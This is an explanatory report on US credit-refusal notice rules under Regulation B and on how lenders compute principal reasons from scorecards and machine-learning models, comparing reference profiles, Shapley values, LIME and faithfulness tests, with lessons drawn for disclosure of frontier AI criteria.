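# Do disclosed decision criteria change opaque models? Evidence from credit scoring and lessons for frontier AI

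## What must a lender tell a refused applicant, and what may it keep back?

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the main factors that counted against the applicant, but it need not reveal its model. Congress created the duty to give reasons in the 1970s as part of a law against discrimination in lending. The duty applies whether a loan officer or a computer model assessed the application, and it covers machine-learning models that the lender's own staff may find hard to describe.

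Some developers of advanced AI systems now publish the criteria they intend their systems to follow, while the systems themselves remain opaque. Supporters of this disclosure generally expect that owners who must show their criteria will build better models, and that people assessed by a model will be able to challenge it. American lenders have had such a duty to applicants for about fifty years, which is long enough to check both expectations.

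### Scores and scorecards

A credit score is a number that ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. The simplest model that produces one is a scorecard, which gives points for each characteristic of the applicant and adds them up. The lender picks a pass mark and refuses applicants who fall below it. Analysts set the points by working out which characteristics went with repayment among past borrowers. Here is a small scorecard for a car loan, with invented figures.

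| Characteristic | This applicant | Points | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 8 months | 10 | 40 |
| Time in current job | 6 years | 45 | 50 |
| Late payments in the past two years | One | 25 | 60 |
| Age of automobile | 11 years | 15 | 30 |
| Debt relative to income | Moderate | 40 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **135** | **240** |

If the pass mark is 150, this applicant is 15 points short. Real scorecards have more lines, and many lenders also buy a score that a specialist firm computes from credit bureau files, which record people's past borrowing and repayment. Newer machine-learning models have no fixed points for each line, because the effect of one characteristic can depend on the others. Lenders have the same legal duty whichever of these methods they use.

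### How the duty came about

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending only on grounds of sex or marital status. The first version of Regulation B, the Federal Reserve Board's rules implementing the act, required lenders to give reasons only to refused applicants who asked for them. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance to the forbidden grounds, and put the duty to explain into the statute. They entitled every applicant who suffers "adverse action" to a statement of the "specific reasons" for it.

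Adverse action includes a refusal or revocation of credit, a change in the terms of an existing credit arrangement, and a refusal to lend in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms that the applicant requested. It does not include refusing further credit to someone already in default, or refusing credit beyond a limit that the lender had set earlier. Congress also addressed statistical scoring in the same amendments, which let a lender use an "empirically derived credit system" that considers age if the system is statistically sound and does not count an elderly applicant's age against them.

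Lenders fought the requirement to give reasons for a refusal. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a survey of the law's first years, the law professor Rohner (1979) called the provisions on reasons probably the most hotly contested in the early regulation and the 1976 amendments. Much of the complaint in Congress was about cost, according to a memorandum in the White House's *H.R. 6516* (1976), the file that went to President Ford with the bill. The general counsel of the Office of Consumer Affairs in the health department, who wrote the memorandum, thought the extra cost negligible. Another statute already required nearly all of these lenders to send a notice when they refused someone because of a credit report.

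The memorandum also states that the government hoped creditors who had to explain their actions and standards would have an incentive to judge applicants "only on relevant criteria", and that applicants who knew the reasons could check whether the credit bureau's information was accurate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that took over Regulation B in 2011, has described similar purposes. Citing the Senate committee's report on the 1976 bill, the CFPB (2024) wrote that the notice helps to prevent and identify discrimination, tells applicants why a lender turned them down so that they can improve their standing, and lets them correct a lender's mistakes.

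The prediction about incentives assumes that creditors would explain both their actions and their standards, as the general counsel wrote. The regulation that followed requires much less.

### What the notice must contain

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains the section of Regulation B that sets the detailed rules, along with the official commentary on it. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the decision is adverse, the lender must send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or tells the applicant of a right to them. If the notice only mentions the right, the applicant has 60 days to ask for the reasons and the lender has 30 days to answer, so a refusal can lawfully contain no reasons. A lender that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally. A business with revenue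 above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. It may not write only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or "failed to achieve a qualifying score". Either statement would tell the applicant in the table only that their score was too low, without disclosing that they scored 135 and needed 150.

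For scored applications, the commentary also requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not understand how it relates to repayment. The CFPB gives the example of "age of automobile", which the lender must name if it was a principal reason.

Many lenders combine a credit score with human review, and the reasons they give for a refusal must come from the stage at which the application failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses the application, the reasons must come from the factors the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal and the officer then refuses, the reasons must draw on both stages. Some lenders also refuse automatically on a single fact, such as a bankruptcy,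 and must then disclose that fact.

Despite these demands, the lender has two large allowances. First, it "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so the notice may list "length of residence" instead of the clearer "too short a period of residence". Second, although Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders therefore have good reason to treat four as a maximum, but they are also banned from leaving out a principal reason. They can do both only if a refusal never has more than four principal reasons, which is plausible for a scorecard with five lines but much less so for a model with several hundred inputs.

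A lender determines which scorecard factors were the principal reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with others. The commentary accepts more than one method of comparison, and the choice of method can change which reasons the lender lists.

A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a second list when someone uses a credit score and takes adverse action based at least partly on a credit report. That person must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it, generally up to four, with a fifth allowed if the number of recent credit inquiries was one of them. The key factors must be in order of importance, which § 1002.9 does not require. The Act also covers employers, landlords and insurers who act on such reports.

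The key factors behind an applicant's credit score can differ from the principal reasons for the lender's decision. A bureau score might be low mainly because of old late payments, while the lender refused because the applicant's income was too small for the loan. The CFPB's commentary therefore states that giving the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons. A lender often has to send both lists, and sample forms in Regulation B combine them on one page.

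Section 1002.9 does not require the lender to disclose the points on each line, the pass mark, how far short the applicant fell, or what change would have been enough. The lender also doesn't have to reveal factors that it scored but that were not principal reasons for the refusal. Our applicant might learn that "length of residence" and "late payments" counted against her, but not that she was 15 points short.

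A lender may keep its scorecard from a refused applicant, but may have to produce it in a lawsuit. The 1976 amendments provide that nothing in the Act prevents "discovery of a creditor's credit granting standards". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand documents from the other, so an applicant who sues can seek the scorecard. A lender that breaks the Act owes actual damages, and the 1976 text added punitive damages of up to $10,000 for an individual. For a class action, it capped punitive damages at $500,000 or one per cent of the lender's net worth, whichever was less. Few people will sue over a refused car loan to see a scorecard, so most applicants will get only the notice.

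### The law at the end of 2026

Machine-learning models make these rules harder to follow, because a lender may be unable to tell which factors drove a particular refusal. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the duty to state specific reasons still applies when a model is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons accurately.

A follow-up, Circular 2023-03, dealt with vague reasons. Regulation B's sample forms list common reasons, and the CFPB warned that a lender may not just tick the closest one if it is inaccurate. If a model marks an applicant down for their profession, "insufficient projected income" would likely be too vague, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because of future earnings. Likewise, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing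 history", and might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own, and the sentences they relied on remain in the regulation and its commentary. Under one of those sentences, "checking the closest identifiable factor listed" does not satisfy the duty when the listed reasons are not the factors the lender actually used. The withdrawal did remove the regulator's stated position on how those sentences apply to an algorithm that considers applicants' professions or shopping habits.

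A larger change in April 2026 concerned discrimination rather than the reasons a lender must give. Since 1977 Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", under which an applicant could challenge a neutral-looking rule for its disparate impact, meaning a much worse outcome for a protected group. Rohner described three steps. The applicant uses statistics to show that a criterion falls disproportionately on the group. The lender answers that business necessity justifies the criterion. The applicant may then show that another standard would serve the lender equally well without the effect. Rohner reported that no such claim had succeeded by the time he wrote.

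The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removes the test and states that the Act does not provide for it. The agency argued that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes whose wording refers to the consequences of an action, that the Act has no such wording, and that the Federal Reserve Board had relied on committee reports alone for the test. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Critics argued that Congress had borrowed the phrase "on the basis of" from the Supreme Court's leading case on disparate impact in employment, and that courts had consistently read the Act to allow such claims. The CFPB counted two appeals courts that had found disparate-impact liability under the Act and two that had assumed it without deciding, and considered their reasoning thin. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the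 Act allows these claims.

The rule does not change the duty to give reasons. It amends four sections of Regulation B and parts of the commentary, but not § 1002.9, which contains that duty. The CFPB determined that the rule creates no new or revised disclosure requirements, and a rewritten comment still directs lenders to notify rejected applicants "as required by § 1002.9". The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

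The change still limits what an applicant can do with a notice. An applicant who reads "length of residence" might suspect that the factor shuts out recent immigrants far more often than others. She could have based a claim on that effect under the old text, but under the new one she has to show that the lender designed or applied the factor as a proxy, intending to disadvantage that group. Home loans are a partial exception, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and some state laws allow them too.

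A rule of 1 May 2026 on small-business lending dropped the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's summary page for the regulation. Applicants keep their right to the reasons, but researchers lose a source that could have shown which reasons lenders give. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act against some lenders, stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

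The April rule may not last. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn it. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, Rouzer (2026) describes the complaint in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls it the second suit against the rule. The plaintiffs challenge the removal of the effects test and two other changes, neither of which affects the notice.

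### Constrain or decorate

Even if every notice is lawful, the disclosure duty may not achieve what was hoped for in 1976. The duty *constrains* a lender if it changes the lender's model or the decisions the model produces. It *decorates* if it merely adds reasons to decisions that would have been the same without it. Both terms describe the duty's effect, not whether that effect is good. A lender that drops a useful predictor because it would look strange in a refusal letter has been constrained, though perhaps not in the way the general counsel had in mind.

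So the test is whether the model changes. Nobody can observe the model a lender would have built under a different law, so the evidence has to be indirect: factors that lenders dropped because they could not defend them in a notice, simpler models they chose over more accurate ones, or differences between decisions the duty covers and similar ones it doesn't. A lender's assurance that it takes explanation seriously is much weaker evidence than any of these.

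The other test is whether a refused applicant can challenge the decision. A duty to give reasons could pass this test without changing any model, if the reasons helped applicants find errors that lenders then corrected. *Contestation* means challenging a decision as mistaken or unlawful, with a chance of having it corrected. It differs from *recourse*, which takes the lender's rule as given and means a change the applicant can make that would reverse the decision.

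Both are open to the applicant in the table, if she can find them. Suppose the late payment on her file belongs to somebody else. A notice that reads "late payments" would lead her to the error, and once the credit bureau removes it, she gains 35 points and passes with 170. Or suppose the file is correct. A notice that reads "debt relative to income" would point her to the right line of the scorecard, and paying down enough debt to earn the full 60 points on that line would bring her to 155. But the lender need not tell her how much to repay, or even that repaying would be enough.

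## How does a score become four reasons?

A scoring model produces a number, but an adverse action notice has to give reasons in words. To find them, the lender scores the applicant and chooses a reference profile for comparison, either another applicant or an average. The lender then measures how far the applicant falls short of the reference on each factor, ranks the shortfalls, and translates the largest into standard phrases called reason codes. The arithmetic is easy for a scorecard and harder for a machine-learning model. With either, the lender's choices can change the reasons without changing the refusal.

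### One applicant, three references

The scorecard below uses invented figures for five factors of the kind found in credit bureau files. Utilisation is the share of available credit the applicant is using, inquiries are recent applications for credit, and account mix is the variety of loans and cards the applicant holds. More points are better for every factor, so an applicant with many recent inquiries earns few points for them.

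| Factor | This applicant | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 90 | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Utilisation | 40 | 60 | 62 | 70 |
| Length of history | 30 | 45 | 40 | 75 |
| Inquiries | 25 | 28 | 30 | 35 |
| Account mix | 35 | 30 | 38 | 50 |
| **Total** | **220** | **263** | **295** | **380** |

The cut-off is 260, so the lender refuses. To find the reasons, it subtracts the applicant's points from the reference's points on each line.

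| Factor | Shortfall against those just above the cut-off | Shortfall against all applicants | Shortfall against the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| Utilisation | 20 | 22 | 30 |
| Length of history | 15 | 10 | 45 |
| Inquiries | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Account mix | None (5 ahead) | 3 | 15 |
| **Two largest** | **Utilisation, length of history** | **Payment history, utilisation** | **Payment history, length of history** |

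A notice with two reasons lists a different pair under each reference, even though the applicant, the scorecard and the refusal are the same. A lender can therefore change the reasons in its notices without changing its model, so a change in those reasons from one year to the next is not enough to show that the duty has constrained the model.

Most of the disagreement comes from payment history. The applicant scored 90 of the 150 points available for it, and the average applicant scores much higher. But people who barely pass average only 100, so a patchy payment record does little to distinguish this applicant from them, and high utilisation does more.

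The choice of reference makes less difference in a longer notice. With four reasons, both averages produce the same list (payment history, utilisation, length of history and inquiries) in a different order, and Regulation B does not require any order. Using the maximum replaces inquiries with account mix, even though the applicant does better on account mix than people who narrowly pass. But this scorecard has only five factors, so four reasons cover nearly all of it. For a model with hundreds of inputs, four reasons leave out far more, and the choice of reference matters more.

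*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. It reasons that a notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and to show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. Comparing them with someone far inside the approved group does neither well.

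Even a reference near the cut-off does not show the applicant how to pass. If our applicant raised her utilisation and length of history to the averages for people just above the line, she would gain 35 points but still be refused, at 255. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that comparisons with averages pick out an applicant's most extreme deficiencies, not the near-misses that would be easiest to fix. The paper sees some merit in this, because an applicant told only about the easiest fix might never learn what had counted most heavily against her.

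### Is the maximum a permitted reference?

The CFPB's commentary gives the two averages as examples of acceptable methods. It does not mention the maximum, but it accepts any other method that "produces results substantially similar to either of these methods".

Lenders do use the maximum. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues (2021), who work for the large American credit bureau Equifax, call this method "points below maximum" and describe it as an industry standard. They explain it for a logistic regression, a statistical model that multiplies each characteristic by a fixed weight and adds the results. They subtract the applicant's value on each characteristic from the best possible value, multiply the difference by its weight, and rank the results. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley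 Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, also call a reference at or near the maximum "a common practice", though they thought a percentile such as the median would arguably be more reasonable. Barocas and his co-authors, however, found it unclear whether firms used either of the commentary's own two methods.

According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a research organisation's guide to current lending practice, the maximum has the practical advantage of staying fixed when lenders move their cut-offs in response to the economy or competition. The Equifax researchers favoured it because they held that an explanation should not draw on any other consumer's data. Taken literally, that principle would rule out both of the commentary's examples, since each compares the applicant with the average of other people.

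Whether the maximum is lawful therefore depends on its results, but the commentary does not define "substantially similar". In the example, a two-reason notice based on the maximum shares one reason with each of the commentary's methods, and a four-reason notice shares three. The differences are also systematic. Comparing applicants with the maximum favours factors that carry many points, because applicants can lose more on them, and factors on which almost nobody does well. The average applicant in the example earns 40 of 75 points for length of history, so most people would appear to have a serious problem with it. Widespread use does not establish that the maximum is lawful, so a lender that relies on it should check the results against one of the two averages on its own applicants.

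### When the factors interact

Line-by-line subtraction works only if the points for each line are fixed, and in many machine-learning models they aren't. A gradient-boosted model, for instance, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. In such a model, high utilisation can lower the score more for a borrower with a two-year record and recent missed payments than for one with a spotless fifteen-year record.

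Suppose a model uses only two features and a higher score means more risk. The reference profile has a long credit history and low utilisation, and scores 10. Changing only the history to short raises the score to 12, while changing only utilisation to high raises it to 16. The refused applicant has both a short history and high utilisation, and scores 26. We can divide the 16-point gap between the two features by starting from the reference profile and changing one feature at a time until it matches the applicant's.

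| Order of change | Added by short history | Added by high utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| History first | 2 | 14 |
| Utilisation first | 10 | 6 |
| **Average of the two orders** | **6** | **10** |

Whichever feature changes last gets the extra 8 points that appear only when both problems are present. Averaging over the orders splits those points equally, and the two averages still add up to 16. They are the features' Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised the method in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. For a model with *n* features, which together form the set *K*, the Shapley value of feature *k* is

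$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq K\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*S* is a set of features already changed to the applicant's values, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the remaining features keep their reference values. The term in square brackets is the change in score when feature *k* is changed next. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* change before *k*. With two features, each order has a weight of one half, as in the table.

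For a scorecard, the order makes no difference, so the Shapley value is the shortfall in points. The method extends the older subtraction to models with interactions, but it still requires a reference. Computing the values directly from the formula also requires a score for every mixture of applicant and reference, which means 1,024 scores for ten features and more than a million for twenty. For models made of decision trees, some algorithms use the tree structure to compute the exact values much faster. For most other complex models with hundreds of features, lenders have to approximate the values or combine features first.

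Many lenders estimate Shapley values with SHAP, a free software library. By default, many of its tools compare the applicant with a random sample of the data used to develop the model, so a lender that keeps the default may be choosing a reference group without noticing. FinRegLab reports that many lenders instead compare the applicant with approved applicants, because the notice has to explain a refusal.

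### The Wells Fargo procedure

The procedure that Nair and colleagues developed at Wells Fargo compares each refused applicant with a single approved profile. It converts the model's estimated probability of default to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of no default. Credit models usually add up their factors on this scale. The procedure then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the approved profile among the model's features. It changes closely related features together as one group. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure, according to Shanklin and colleagues.

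Grouping avoids impossible combinations of values. Utilisation is the balance divided by the credit limit, so a profile that combines the applicant's balance with the reference's limit and utilisation would usually be inconsistent. A model's score for such a profile means little, because the training data contained no profiles like it.

The Wells Fargo researchers demonstrated the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten features. The distribution of each feature came from credit bureau data. They fitted a neural network, constrained so that, for example, more late payments could never lower the estimated risk. The hypothetical lender refused anyone whose estimated chance of default was above 25 per cent. For the approved profile, they set each feature at its 75th percentile, which gave a 1.6 per cent chance of default.

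One refused applicant had an estimated chance of default of 85.8 per cent. Before the researchers grouped the model's ten features, the four largest contributions to the gap were the number of accounts 30 days late (31.3 per cent of it), the total amount past due (28.9), credit age (26.5) and the number of accounts 60 days late (16.6). These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because other features counted in the applicant's favour. A four-reason notice based on these figures would have mentioned late payment three times. After the researchers combined the features into five groups, late payments accounted for 75.7 per cent of the gap and credit age for 30.2. No other group counted against the applicant, so only two reasons remained.

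The approved profile was far from the threshold, and Shanklin and co-authors would prefer one much closer to it. The procedure allows this, and the Wells Fargo team even considered using the nearest point at which the applicant would have passed. That would show the smallest change needed, but a model only estimates where this boundary lies. Each applicant would also have a different reference, which the team thought might be hard to explain to customers.

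Shapley values have another problem, whichever reference is used. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting utilisation alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If a bureau had reported the wrong utilisation figure, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

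Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would solve this case but fail in another. Suppose a model adds a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad, and an applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that handles both cases, and Regulation B does not say how to divide a joint effect. The dispute over how to test whether a computed reason is accurate is wider than this, but a lender has to decide how to treat joint effects before it can print a notice.

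### How much the reference matters in practice

The five-factor scorecard was built to make the three references disagree. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, October 2026) gives a better idea of how often the choice of reference matters. They simulated credit bureau records in which a known formula determined each person's risk of default, so they could compare a fitted model's reasons with those the true formula would give. Nobody can make this comparison with real borrowers. Sudjianto was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers.

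Each record had six groups of features: revolving credit (mainly credit cards), missed payments, age of the credit file, recent applications for credit, instalment loans, and public records such as court judgments. The researchers ran the simulation five times, with 300,000 records each time. They fitted a gradient-boosted model to 100,000 of them and set a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20 per cent. They took 400 refused applicants from each run, compared each with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed, and computed grouped Shapley values.

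Replacing the fitted model with the true formula, while keeping the same 50 references, changed the leading reason for 6.8 per cent of applicants. The next test kept the model fixed and replaced a random draw of people who had narrowly passed with those whose records the model's trees treated most like the applicant's. This changed the leading reason for 32 per cent. The choice of references therefore changed the leading reason more than four times as often as the model's errors did.

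Both sets came from the same narrow band of successful applicants, the group in the commentary's first example. Even if a lender compared refused applicants only with people who had narrowly passed, about a third of its leading reasons would still depend on which of those people it picked.

One simulated applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of a credit limit of about $31,000. The random references also used 53 per cent of their limits on average, but only 54 per cent of them had missed any payments. Compared with them, missed payments contributed 1.87 to the gap in log-odds, and revolving credit counted slightly in the applicant's favour. The similar references had all missed payments but used only 27 per cent of their limits. Compared with them, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and missed payments 0.61. The case is not typical, because the researchers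 picked this applicant for the large change in the two contributions.

Two notices that look lawful can lead with different reasons and both name a real weakness, as they did for the applicant above. The support for this comes from the study's main subject, another measure called conditional weight of evidence. It tracks how much one group of features changes the odds of default once the rest of the record is known. Suppose people with otherwise identical records default 10 per cent of the time, and learning about an applicant's credit cards raises the estimate to 20 per cent. The odds have then risen by a factor of 2.25, and the weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81. For the applicant above, both missed payments (2.01) and revolving credit (1.05) pointed towards default. The researchers do not offer the measure as a way to choose reasons for a notice, because it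 describes what a feature reveals about risk and not why one score is worse than another.

The percentages come from a simulation with only six groups of features and strong interactions deliberately built in. The model fitted the data well, and a worse one would presumably have differed from the true formula more often. The percentages also cover only the leading reason. A notice listing four of the six groups would probably have changed less, as it did for the scorecard.

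### Hundreds of features, a few phrases

The last step turns the ranked factors into words. Lenders' models can use anywhere from dozens to thousands of variables, while a notice usually has room for four or five reasons. Lenders therefore draw up a list of reason codes in advance and assign each variable to one code, which many variables can share. FinRegLab gives the example of a model that considers a customer's average, highest and lowest card balances, all of which a lender might report as "high credit card balances".

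This list also affects which reasons appear on the notice. Suppose three balance variables contribute 4 each to an applicant's shortfall and a past bankruptcy contributes 9. The bankruptcy ranks first if each variable has its own code, but second if the lender groups the balance variables under one code, because together they contribute 12. A broad code tends to rank higher because it combines contributions from many variables, and a problem that the lender splits across several narrow codes may not appear at all.

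The result also depends on whether the lender groups variables before or after computing their contributions. Lenders appear most often to compute a value for each variable and then add up the values under each code. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that this sum does not generally equal the Shapley value of the group. In the Wells Fargo example, the three late-payment features accounted for 76.8 per cent of the gap when computed separately and 75.7 per cent when computed as a group. Credit age's share rose from 26.5 to 30.2 per cent, although its definition had not changed. The ranking did not change in this example, but it might when contributions are closer together.

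Broad phrases also lose detail that an applicant could use. "Recent delinquencies on credit accounts" covers both a missed card payment and a mortgage three months overdue. If the notice instead read "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans", someone who had never been late on a mortgage would spot the error. But FinRegLab also saw an advantage in the vaguer wording, because the precise phrase might lead people to pay their mortgage first and neglect other debts that would damage their score just as much. A code that merges several time periods can also leave the applicant unsure whether last month's balance or last year's was the problem.

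A stated reason can also omit whether a value was too high or too low. Some models count both too few and too many credit accounts as signs of risk, so an applicant given the reason "number of credit lines" can't tell which applies. Some lenders use separate codes for the two cases, which Regulation B permits but does not require.

A reason that doesn't say whether a value was too high or too low could have misled the applicant with the overdue account. Their oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet when they were compared with the random references, the age of their file was the second-largest contribution to the refusal. In the simulation's formula, people who use much of their credit are less risky if their files are young. The researchers invented this effect to test their methods and did not present it as a fact about borrowers. A notice based on that comparison would have listed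 "length of credit history", and the applicant would almost certainly have thought 24 years was too short.

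## Do the computed reasons match what the model did?

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what the model did in a given case. The reasons computed from a scorecard are almost certain to be faithful, because the lender finds them by subtracting the same points that produced the score. For machine-learning models, lenders usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after developers have built the model, and that method can pick out the wrong features.

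Both hopes for disclosure depend on faithful reasons. An applicant given an unfaithful reason may look for errors in the wrong part of their credit file. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a lender could also refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and give an innocuous reason, in which case the duty to explain would do little to discourage discrimination.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

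In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023), then at Stanford University, worked with FinRegLab to test whether commercial and open-source tools could find the features behind a credit refusal. They knew of no other public, independent test of such tools under American lending rules.

The researchers used credit bureau records for about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. They derived 652 features from these records, covering debts, late payments, credit limits and inquiries, and trained models to predict which applicants would default within two years of opening a card. The two simpler models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used the same 44 features, while the two complex models, gradient-boosted trees and a larger neural network, used all 652.

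The complex models predicted default better. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The logistic regression reached 0.820 and the boosted trees 0.871. A lender that chose this logistic regression because it was easier to explain would give up that extra accuracy. But the gap may come as much from the extra features as from the type of model, since the small neural network scored only 0.802 with the same 44 features as the logistic regression.

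The researchers then sampled 3,000 applicants for whom the boosted trees predicted a chance of default above 10 per cent, and treated them as if they had been refused credit. Five technology companies used their own tools to list the four features that had counted most against each applicant. The researchers' open-source versions brought the total to nine sets of answers.

Six of the nine came from SHAP, the software that estimates Shapley values. The other three came from LIME, which generates artificial applicants similar to the real one, scores them with the complex model, and fits a simple linear model to those scores. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

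### Two tests of the four features

Nobody knew the true reasons for these refusals, so the researchers looked for consequences that good reasons should have.

The first test compared applicants with similar values on the features given as reasons. Suppose a tool attributes a refusal to two recent late payments, six inquiries, a three-year-old file and 90 per cent utilisation. The researchers would find another applicant with values as close as possible to those four, regardless of the rest of the record, and check whether the model refused that person too. If it didn't, something other than the four features must have mattered.

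In the second test, perturbation, the researchers changed the four features in the applicant's favour where they could, within the range found in the data, and ran the model again. If the four features are good reasons, changing them should lower the estimated risk more than changing other features would. For both tests, the researchers used four randomly chosen features as a benchmark.

| Source of the four features | Complex models: look-alikes accepted | Complex models: applicants approved after the changes | Logistic regression: look-alikes accepted | Logistic regression: applicants approved after the changes |
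|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Shapley values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A faithful method should have a low figure for look-alikes and a high one for approvals. On the complex models, raw Shapley values did much better than LIME on both. LIME was barely better than chance, and when the researchers tried to improve the features it picked, the estimated risk often rose. The best result is less impressive when compared with the benchmark, because the models refused 96 per cent of the look-alikes that matched on Shapley features but also 67 per cent of those that matched on random ones.

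"Raw" here means that the four features were those that contributed most towards refusal. Two of the SHAP answers instead ranked features by the size of their contribution in either direction, so the list could include features that had helped the applicant. With that ranking, the complex models accepted between 15 and 24 per cent of look-alikes. A lender could therefore make good reasons much worse just by sorting the same software's output differently.

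Even the best tools had only a modest effect in the perturbation test. Improving the four features got at most 15 per cent of applicants past the complex models. With raw Shapley values, the estimated chance of default fell by about four percentage points on average. Results for the companies' own models ranged from 11 to 38 per cent.

The reasons could still be correct despite these low figures. Many applicants were far above the 10 per cent cut-off, and in a model with hundreds of features, each feature has a small effect. The test also changed features in isolation, so it might erase an applicant's 30-day late payments but leave the 60-day ones. Look-alikes tend to resemble the applicant on related features too, which helps explain why the model refused nearly all of them. Blattner and Spiess concluded that a listed feature stands for a group of correlated ones, and that naming it alone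 probably gives an incomplete account.

### Why "accurate" has no single measure

For the logistic regression, Shapley values do better on the look-alike test (9 per cent against 18), but LIME does better on the perturbation test (16 per cent against 9). Logistic regression is among the easiest models to inspect, so model complexity cannot fully explain why the two tests rank the methods differently.

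Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight published measures of faithfulness and sorted them into three families. The first family tests whether the contributions a method assigns to features predict how the score changes when those features change. The second tests whether altering the listed features moves the score a lot. The third tests whether the listed features are enough to keep the score where it is when the other features change. The perturbation test belongs to the second family, and the look-alike test is close to the third.

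Their applicant with two interacting problems shows how the measures conflict. Short history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, for a total of 9.5. Below, we apply one test from the second family and one from the third to three possible two-reason notices.

| Factors on the notice | Fall in log-odds if both are corrected | Log-odds that remain if everything else is corrected |
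|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | **5.5** |
| Utilisation, missed payments | **7** | 3 |
| Length of history, utilisation | 4 | 4 |

By the first test, the best notice lists utilisation and missed payments, because correcting utilisation removes the whole joint effect. (A notice listing length of history and missed payments would tie with it.) By the second test, that notice is the worst of the three, because high utilisation does no harm without a short history. The best notice by this test lists missed payments and inquiries, the same reasons the Shapley method selects. But the Shapley values fail a simple test from the remaining family. They assign utilisation half of the joint effect, which implies that correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 2, when it would lower them by 4.

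Better measurement would not settle this, because the tests correctly measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of factors can mean either that the refusal depended on these factors or that they were enough to produce it, and that "accurate" has no definite meaning until someone chooses between the two. They think the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose.

In lending, the different purposes of a refusal notice favour different rankings of reasons. The Shapley ranking does not count one joint effect twice, so it suits a notice that divides responsibility for the refusal among factors. But a notice is also supposed to help people find errors, which favours listing utilisation. Regulation B requires that reasons accurately describe the factors scored, and does not specify which of these meanings applies.

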